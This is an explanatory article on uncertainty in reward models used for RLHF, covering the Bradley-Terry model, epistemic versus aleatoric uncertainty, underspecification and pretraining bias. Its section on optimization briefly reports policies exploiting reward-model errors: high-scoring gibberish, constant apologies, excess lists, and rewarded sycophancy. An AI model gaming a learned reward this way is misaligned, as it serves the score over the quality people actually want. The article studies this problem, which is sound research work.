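# Epistemic uncertainty in reward models for language-model alignment

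## Reward models, preference data and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is supposed to measure how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer.

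People can compare only a limited number of answers, so the reward model must also score responses unlike any they compared. Some of its scores will be wrong because the data were too few or too narrow. Uncertainty that comes from such gaps in the data is called epistemic, and more data could reduce it. The usual reward model outputs only a score, with no estimate of how far off that score may be.

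### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, in which a human annotator picks the better of two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt. These comparisons are expensive to collect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work, and early summarization projects needed roughly that many. Even a large dataset can contain poor judgments. One 2019 project collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, and its model learned to copy the opening sentences of the article. The researchers blamed hurried annotators, who had favoured copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

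To build the reward model, developers usually start with a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single real number, then train the whole network on the comparisons. The comparisons record choices rather than scores, so training requires a way to relate the two.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, bridges it. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

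$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The margin is the difference between the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. So under this model, annotators split on responses of similar quality and mostly agree when one response is far better.

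Training then means finding parameters $\theta$ under which the observed choices are as probable as possible. As *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sets out, this is the same as minimizing the binary cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

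where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the annotator chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one that lost. If the model gives the winner a margin of 2, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. If it gives the loser a margin of 2, the comparison adds 2.13. When many annotators judge the same pair and 70 percent choose the first response, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.7. The size of a margin thus encodes how one-sided the judgments are.

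### How the score steers a language model

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers rarely maximize the score alone. They usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

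$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

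This objective has a known exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Under this formula, if the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of that response against any correctly scored rival rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. An error that would barely change a ranking of ordinary responses can therefore largely determine what the optimized policy writes.

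Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gleave and Irving described an extreme case from the early work, in which reinforcement learning produced language models that wrote high-scoring gibberish. The KL penalty was the usual remedy, but they noted that it can limit performance on tasks far from the language model's original training data. The penalty also depends only on the distance from the reference model, not on how many similar comparisons support the reward model's score for a particular response.

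### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and further data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

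To put numbers on the two, one needs a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after one has taken the data into account. A few reward functions may fit the comparisons about equally well and still disagree on a new pair. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers the first response of some pair and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the Bradley-Terry probability of $Y=1$ under the reward function with parameters $\theta$. The law of total variance then gives

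$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[Y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The first term on the right measures how much the plausible reward functions disagree about the probability. The second averages, over those functions, the Bernoulli variance that would remain if one knew which was right.

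The other standard decomposition uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$\underbrace{H[Y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[Y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived both forms for neural networks with uncertain weights. In the entropy form, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the posterior on the weights. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the prediction with the weights fixed, averaged over the same posterior. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, which equals the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$, the expected amount of information that one label provides about the weights.

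In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) tie the choice of uncertainty measure to the decision at stake, because the loss function for that decision determines the measure. If a forecaster must give a single number and is scored by squared error, the expected loss of the best forecast is the variance. If the forecaster must give a whole distribution and is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, that expected loss is the entropy.

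Under the plain Bradley-Terry assumption, each label is a random draw with probability $p_\theta$, so the randomness of labels is aleatoric. The reward function that determines this probability is fixed and has no noise, so all uncertainty about it is epistemic. *RewardUQ* adopts this reading as the more common one. Some other models predict a variance for each score, which assumes that the reward itself is noisy.

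Uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the label can still differ greatly in size. Suppose the posterior leaves a margin uncertain by 1 in either direction. Around a margin of 0, the preference probability then ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. Around a margin of 5, it ranges only from 0.982 to 0.998, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. An annotator's next choice is almost certain in the second case, but the reward is as uncertain as in the first. Policy optimization uses the reward, so a small epistemic term for the label does not ensure that the score is accurate.

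### Two pairs with the same prediction

In a hypothetical example, a thousand annotators judge response pair A and split 500 to 500, while nobody judges pair B. For simplicity, the preference probability for each pair has an independent uniform prior, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any judgments are collected.

For pair A, the 1,000 judgments turn the uniform prior into a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 501, a narrow peak around 0.5. For pair B the posterior is still the prior. Both have a mean of 0.5, so the predicted probability is the same, and so is the variance of the next label, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The parts differ:

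| | Pair A (500 to 500) | Pair B (never judged) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label variance, total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.2498 | 0.167 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0002 | 0.083 |
| Entropy in nats, total | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.6926 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0005 | 0.193 |

The epistemic part of the variance is more than 300 times as large for B as for A. In terms of margins, the standard deviation is about 0.06 for A and about 1.8 for B. The data establish that pair A is very nearly a tie. The responses in pair B might also be equally good, or one might be far worse than the other.

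For a yes-or-no label, total variance and total entropy depend only on the average probability, so neither can distinguish between two posteriors with the same mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin. Someone who knows nothing about its bias and someone who is certain it is fair would both give heads a probability of one half.

More labels are useful for pair B but not for pair A. One more label for B moves its predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33 and cuts the epistemic part from 0.083 to 0.056. Ten labels that split evenly would cut it to 0.019. One more label for A moves the probability by 0.0005 and lowers the epistemic part by less than a millionth. Money spent on further labels for A is wasted, since the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among annotators, which more labels won't remove. Until B has more labels, a cautious system has reason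 to discount any score that favours one of B's responses, but this reason doesn't apply to A.

The figures for B depend on the prior. If the prior had assumed that most pairs are close calls, say with a beta distribution whose parameters both equal 10, the epistemic part would have started at 0.012. A real reward model also shares its parameters across all pairs, so comparisons of similar responses can provide information about B. How much they provide depends on the network and the data, which makes estimation hard in practice.

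### How cleanly the two kinds separate

The table's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a fair die roll, whose outcome is random and whose uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If someone measures every relevant physical quantity, the roll becomes deterministic and no aleatoric uncertainty remains. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can turn what looked like irreducible noise into learnable structure.

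Whether a reward model must treat annotator disagreement as noise depends on the model's input. If the 500 annotators who chose the first response of pair A were all experienced programmers and the other 500 were all beginners, a model that receives only the prompt and the responses would have to treat the split as noise. A model that also receives the annotator's background could predict nearly every label, but it would need enough comparisons from each group. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that, in general, extra input features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model takes more data to fit.

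A different problem arises when the model cannot represent the preferences. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each time with probability 0.7. No scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Unlimited data would drive the epistemic term to zero, and the formula would give a label variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric. The true variance is 0.21, so the decomposition counts 0.04 of model error as noise. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that researchers disagree about how to classify such error. Some treat any error that remains with the best model in the chosen class as aleatoric, while others object that a better class of models would remove it.

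Kirchhof and colleagues go further and dispute that anyone can split the two kinds exactly. They consider a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no probability down to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum when measured by mutual information, because the candidates disagree as much as possible, but close to the minimum under a rival definition that counts how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so the two estimates carried almost the same information. The example they reproduce comes from image classification, and a correlation between estimates does not refute the distinction itself. Simple arithmetic separates the two parts in pairs A and B, but only because the posterior there is exact, and nobody has the exact posterior for a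 large neural network.

Even an exact posterior gives only the expected amount of noise that will remain. The aleatoric part for pair B, 0.167, is an average over the possible values of the true probability. If annotators actually prefer the first response 95 percent of the time, the noise that remains after unlimited labelling is 0.048. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress the same point for the entropy version. With finite data, the mutual information is only an estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, and it can be badly wrong.

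More training data may not reduce a reward model's epistemic uncertainty as it is usually measured. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data removes, can contradict the usual measure, mutual information. In the paper's construction, all training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, and the model must predict labels in a second region, where a hidden bit fixes them. By the usual measure, all the uncertainty about the second region is epistemic. No amount of data from the first region reduces it, although a single label from the second removes it entirely.

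Young's remedy is to ask which way of collecting data would reduce a given uncertainty. If every preference comparison concerns cooking and the policy now gives legal advice, another 100,000 cooking comparisons may leave the scores for legal advice as uncertain as before. Adding only a few legal comparisons may not help much either. In a noisy version of the construction, where a small share of the training data comes from the second region, Young shows that $n$ samples help very little unless that share is at least on the order of $1/n$, so that the sample can be expected to contain about one case or more from that region.

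## How limited preference data leaves rewards undetermined

No finite set of comparisons determines a single reward function. A reward with only two parameters is enough to illustrate this, and to explain why another 100,000 cooking comparisons might not improve the scores for legal advice.

### A reward with two features

Suppose two numbers describe every response, $\phi_1$ for its accuracy and $\phi_2$ for the formality of its tone. The reward is a weighted sum,

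$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta_1\,\phi_1(x,y) + \theta_2\,\phi_2(x,y),$$

with unknown weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a judgment depends only on the margin. Here the margin is $\theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2$, where $z$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. If both responses are equally formal, $z_2$ is 0 and $\theta_2$ drops out. The annotator's choice is then just as probable if people love formality as if they hate it.

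The information matrix measures how tightly a set of comparisons constrains the weights:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, z_i z_i^{\top} + \Lambda_0, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

Each comparison adds information only along its own feature difference $z_i$. The factor $w_i$ depends on the predicted preference probability $p_i$, falling from 0.25 for an even match to 0.045 at a margin of 3, where the outcome is nearly certain and so provides little information about the exact size of the margin. The term $\Lambda_0$ represents the prior, and is the identity matrix if the prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace approximation uses the inverse of $\Lambda$ to approximate the posterior covariance.

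Now let annotators judge 100 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in accuracy and not at all in formality, with $w = 0.25$ each time. Then

$$\Lambda = 100 \times 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviation of $\theta_1$ falls to $1/\sqrt{26}$, about 0.20, while that of $\theta_2$ stays at 1.0. Another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind turn the 26 into 2,526, and $\theta_2$ is still as uncertain as it was before anyone judged anything. Ten comparisons that differ in formality would do more for it:

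| Comparisons collected | Standard deviation of $\theta_1$ (accuracy) | Standard deviation of $\theta_2$ (formality) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 that differ in accuracy | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 10,100 that differ in accuracy | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 100 in accuracy, 10 in formality | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 100 in accuracy, 100 in formality | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The uncertainty carries over to new responses. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the margin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}z}$. If the responses differ by 1 in both features, the standard deviation is 1.02 after the first 100 comparisons and 1.00 after 10,100. Adding the ten formality comparisons to the first 100, instead of the extra 10,000, reduces it to 0.57.

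A dataset's value therefore depends on its coverage, the range of differences between responses that it contains, as well as its size. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove that their estimates converge for linear rewards. Their proof assumes coverage in every direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $zz^{\top}$, weighted by the annotators' reliability, is above zero. This eigenvalue is the information per comparison in the least-covered direction. It is zero in the accuracy-only dataset, so the guarantee doesn't apply however large that dataset grows.

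Real features also tend to vary together. Suppose that in all 100 pairs the more accurate response is also more formal, by the same amount. The comparisons reduce the standard deviation of the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ to 0.20, but the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. A reward model can predict preferences in such pairs very well even though the data don't show whether annotators were rewarding accuracy or formality. If a new response is more formal than its rival but equally accurate, the reward margin between them has a standard deviation of 0.71.

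In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) built reward models on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters whose last layer produces 2,048 features. Fewer than 2,048 comparisons would necessarily provide no information about at least one direction in this feature space. Even a much larger dataset can contain little information about many directions, because its responses differ mostly in a few common ways.

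### A constant that no comparison can fix

Comparisons also leave the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined, but this does no harm. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every margin for that prompt unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 imply the same preference probability as scores of 102 and 101. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so for any reward function $r(x,y)$ and any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone, $r(x,y)+C(x)$ has the same training loss as $r(x,y)$.

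In the linear example, a feature that depends only on the prompt has a difference of zero in every pair, so comparisons can't provide any information about its weight. That weight also doesn't affect the choice among responses to a prompt. Best-of-$n$ sampling returns the same response whatever its value, and in the exact solution for the optimized policy, the factor $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$ multiplies every response's unnormalized probability and cancels in normalization. The weight on formality, by contrast, does affect the policy's choices, and the right comparisons would determine it.

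The constant does matter to anyone who compares raw scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network with one output layer, then froze the network and trained ten output layers on top of it, all on the same dataset of about 50,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, they measured how much the ten scores for the same response varied, on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the category of prompt. For the margin between the two responses of a pair, the median variance was only 1.38 on chat prompts and 0.01 on reasoning prompts. Much of the apparent disagreement came from offsets that have no effect on which response wins. Because the ten output layers could differ only in how they weighted the shared network's features, even the margins probably show less disagreement than separately trained networks would.

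Researchers who want to compare scores across models therefore have to remove the constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) did this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero point. The constant also matters if a system compares scores between prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below a fixed threshold.

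### Equal accuracy, different choices

In the linear example, the prior kept a weight without data centred on zero. Standard training does not pull such a weight towards zero. The gradient of the loss on a comparison is a multiple of $z$, so if $z_2$ is 0 in every pair, gradient descent leaves $\theta_2$ at its initial value. A neural reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so where the comparisons provide little information, its scores depend heavily on what that language model learned.

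Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed determined each copy's initial weights and the sample of pretraining text it saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks used human preference comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant.

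On held-out comparisons from the same datasets, the 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate. In predicting which summary annotators preferred, the smallest models averaged 65.8 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the largest averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For the assistant replies, accuracy was 66.7 percent at the smallest size and 69.2 percent at the largest, again with a spread of less than a point.

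The models behaved quite differently when they had to choose the best of many responses. The researchers drew up to 64 summaries per post and recorded how often two reward models put the same one first. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Summaries to choose from | Same top choice, different pretraining seeds | Same top choice, same pretraining seed | Agreement by chance |
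|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Larger models agreed no more often than smaller ones. On summaries, the 220-million-parameter models agreed 45 percent of the time, slightly more than the 3-billion-parameter models.

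The scores suggest that these disagreements involve more than near-ties, although some must be harmless because the best few of 64 summaries may be nearly equal. When the 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 according to that model but by only 1.68 according to reward models from other pretraining seeds, so about 24 percent of the apparent improvement vanished. Models from the same pretraining seed gave a gain of 1.96, which reveals only part of this loss. At the other model sizes and on the assistant replies, the loss at the largest number of candidates was between 19 and 26 percent.

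This is called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces good results on data like the training data but variable results elsewhere. The experiment shows that equally accurate reward models can disagree, but not which of them is right, because the judges in these comparisons were also reward models.

Held-out accuracy is also a blunt measure because annotators disagree, so no reward model can predict every label. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability 0.8, two annotators agree on 68 percent of pairs, and even a model with the true reward function predicts only 80 percent of the labels. The average can also hide a serious failure. If 1 percent of the test comparisons concern drug doses, a model that gets them all wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length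 theory of deep learning, likewise warns that a model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of annotators.

### How optimization moves away from the data

Policy optimization seeks out the responses that a reward model scores highest, and these may look unlike anything in the comparisons. The two-feature example shows the mechanism. Suppose training left $\theta_2$ at its starting value of 1, while people in fact mildly dislike formality and the true weight is $-0.5$. Among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, formality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of $s = 0.3$. The exact solution for the optimized policy multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$, which moves the mean formality to

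$$\frac{s^2\,\theta_2}{\beta} = \frac{0.09 \times 1}{0.1} = 0.9$$

when $\beta$ is 0.1. The average response is now as formal as one that lay three standard deviations out before. The learned score has gone up by 0.9 on account of formality and the true reward has gone down by 0.45. The accuracy-only comparisons contain no sign of the problem, and held-out comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal it either.

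Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as optimization went on. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the summarization task, they sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models from different pretraining seeds. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-16 sampling, which has a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from that policy.

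About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the assistant dataset were lists, so on average the labels did not favor lists. But after reinforcement learning against three of the five individual reward models, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed.

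A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but even at that point the policy may produce responses unlike those in the preference data. The assistant comparisons covered responses from a language model with 52 billion parameters, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a much smaller model from a different family. They note that annotators have usually judged responses from a different model than the one being trained.

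When training changes a policy's responses, collecting more comparisons of its old responses doesn't necessarily correct for the shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives an inconsistent estimate of the parameters that suit the updated policy, so the estimate may not approach them even as the dataset grows. The paper proposes retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write, and this improved results on summarization and chat. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses without new labels, and reports better performance on a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse. Because both methods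 reuse old judgments, neither can show what annotators would think of a new style of response if no existing comparison bears on it.

### Disagreement among current reward models

Public preference datasets have grown since these early experiments. The assistant dataset of 2022 had 44,000 comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues used half of them for their reward models. Among the datasets used for recent open reward models, Skywork v0.2 has about 77,000 preference pairs and Unified Feedback has about 850,000. These datasets are still small compared with the variety of prompts and responses that a deployed language model handles.

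In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether datasets of this size override the influence of the starting model. They gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer. Psychologists had already classified some of these words as agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", or communion words, such as "love" and "family". Across ten leading open reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and those built on Google's Gemma ranked communion words higher. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version ranked variations of "Love" highest.

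The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a training method designed to preserve features of the starting model, which may explain the gap.

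Few annotators have ever compared one-word answers, so testing reward models on them is informative about epistemic uncertainty. It shows how the models behave where their data are thin. The researchers trained only small models themselves, but the ten public ones had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The underlying difference between the Llama and Gemma language models appeared at every size the researchers checked, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and generally grew with size, so larger models alone are unlikely to remove the problem.

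Other measurements support this conclusion. An earlier study from the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), found that open reward models differed widely in the scale and range of their scores, and that models with the same base, developer and size tended to rank words similarly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which used full responses instead of single words, found that reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect persisted when the researchers separated the models by training data.

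A reward model disagrees with its annotators most often when they see little difference in quality between the answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected human ratings of different answers to open-ended questions. When people rated two answers about equally, reward models often gave them clearly different scores, and the correlation between human and model ratings dropped significantly. A policy trained on such scores would come to favour one kind of answer where people are happy with several. The paper suggests that the mismatch arises because training pairs usually contain one clearly better response. If so, the training data covers close pairs poorly, and adding more of them would help. Close pairs also have the largest $w$ in the information matrix.

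### What more data can settle

More comparisons of the same kind reliably reduce sampling error along directions the data already cover, as in the two-feature example, where it fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma reward models suggests that larger datasets can also overcome some of the influence of pretraining, at least on the values that Christian and colleagues measured. Only new kinds of comparisons help with directions the data don't cover. These must include responses from the optimized policy, or similar ones, because optimization determines which responses the policy writes.

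Some errors remain even with unlimited data and full coverage. This can happen when the model class can't express the true preferences, as in the earlier example of the preference cycle. Suppose, for example, that annotators want more detail in answers to technical questions, with a weight of $+1$, and less detail in casual conversation, with a weight of $-1$. If a reward model has a single weight for detail and is trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each setting, the estimated weight will approach 0. After 10,100 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation is 0.02, so annotators seem almost certain not to care about detail, even though the true weight in every conversation is 50 standard deviations from the estimate.

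Biased annotators are a separate problem, which more labels from the same people don't fix. If annotators give flattery a weight of 0.5 and the developer wants it to have zero weight, extra labels bring the estimate closer to 0.5. Agreement between reward models doesn't rule out this bias, since all of them may have learned from similar judgments. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which compares a rubric-based reward model with a range of open-weight ones, cautions that closer agreement with existing reward models need not mean better alignment, because preference data can reward sycophancy.

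Annotators who differ in reliability distort the scores in a more predictable way. PRISM, a dataset that Liu and colleagues discuss, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who differ in expertise, attentiveness and values. Suppose 20 percent of annotators systematically choose the worse response. For a pair with a true margin of 2, reliable annotators choose the better response 88 percent of the time, but the mixed group does so only 73 percent. A standard reward model fitted to enough of these labels will estimate a margin of about 1. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but its margin is about half the true one, and more labels from the same mixture won't correct it.

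Liu and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability together with the reward. Their model multiplies the margin, which is the difference in reward between two responses, by a reliability factor that is a function of information about the annotator, such as age or education. A large positive factor means consistent choices, zero means random choices, and a negative factor means a tendency to pick the worse response. But the comparisons determine only the product of reliability and margin, so reversing the sign of every reliability factor and every reward leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Without some outside assumption, no number of comparisons can distinguish reliable annotators from annotators who tend to pick the worse response under the opposite reward function. Liu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that part of the reliability function is known in advance.

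## Why a single score hides the uncertainty

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, point out that the output layer of an ordinary reward model is deterministic and so cannot represent uncertainty. A response like thousands in the training data and a response unlike any of them can both score 2. Training discards some information about this difference, and developers lose more when they convert scores into probabilities or pick the highest-scoring response.

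### Three votes and three thousand

Suppose three annotators judge a pair of responses and all choose the first. Let the margin $m$ be a free parameter that affects no other pair. The likelihood of the votes is $\sigma(m)^3$, which keeps rising as $m$ grows, so the best fit is an infinite margin and a predicted probability of 1. Three thousand unanimous votes have the likelihood $\sigma(m)^{3000}$ and give the same best fit.

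A Bayesian calculation distinguishes the two cases. With a uniform prior on the preference probability, $k$ unanimous votes give a posterior mean of $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which is 0.80 after 3 votes and 0.9997 after 3,000.

The same problem arises when annotators disagree. The maximum-likelihood margin is $\log 3$, or 1.10, whether 3 of 4 annotators prefer the first response or 3,000 of 4,000 do. Under the uniform prior, the central 95 percent of the posterior for the share of people who prefer the first response runs from 0.28 to 0.95 with 4 annotators and from 0.74 to 0.76 with 4,000. After four votes, it is still quite possible that most people prefer the other response.

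*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets in which people compare some items far more often than others. The items are mostly recorded behaviours of simulated robots, though the paper also includes a test on a language model. Xu and colleagues observe that an item can rank near the top after only a few comparisons, and that a Bradley-Terry fit by maximum likelihood is insensitive to how few there were. Such a fit implicitly uses a uniform prior on the reward, which allows rewards to diverge. They instead put a beta prior on the probability that an item beats an average one, which keeps the rewards finite. The simplest beta prior, which is uniform on that probability, puts the posterior peak for the free margin above at $\log(k+1)$ after $k$ unanimous votes. This is 1.39 after three votes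 and 8.0 after 3,000.

Real training runs rarely produce enormous margins, even though many datasets record only one judgment per pair, which makes every pair trivially unanimous. One reason is that pairs share parameters, so raising the margin on one pair also changes the margins on similar pairs, some of which have the opposite label. Short training also limits margins. Suppose a feature appears in only three comparisons, the winner has it each time, and the responses are otherwise equal. One pass of plain gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, raises the feature's weight to 0.15. If the feature appears in 3,000 such comparisons, the weight reaches 5.7.

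Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, works like a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior standard deviation of the free margin is 1, the most probable margin is 0.88 after three unanimous votes and 6.2 after 3,000. However, developers usually average the loss over the dataset. If they also keep the penalty coefficient fixed, three unanimous votes and 3,000 again produce the same margin, because an average of identical terms doesn't depend on their number. To represent a fixed prior, the coefficient has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

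These safeguards pull poorly supported scores towards zero, but the output is still one number. A margin of 0.15 can come from three unanimous votes and a short training run, or from thousands of votes that split 54 to 46.

### From an uncertain margin to a probability

The Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(m)$, converts a margin $m$ of 2 into a preference probability of 0.88. This is correct if the margin is known to be 2. If 2 is only the mean of a wide posterior, the right prediction is the average of $\sigma(m)$ over that posterior, which is closer to 0.5.

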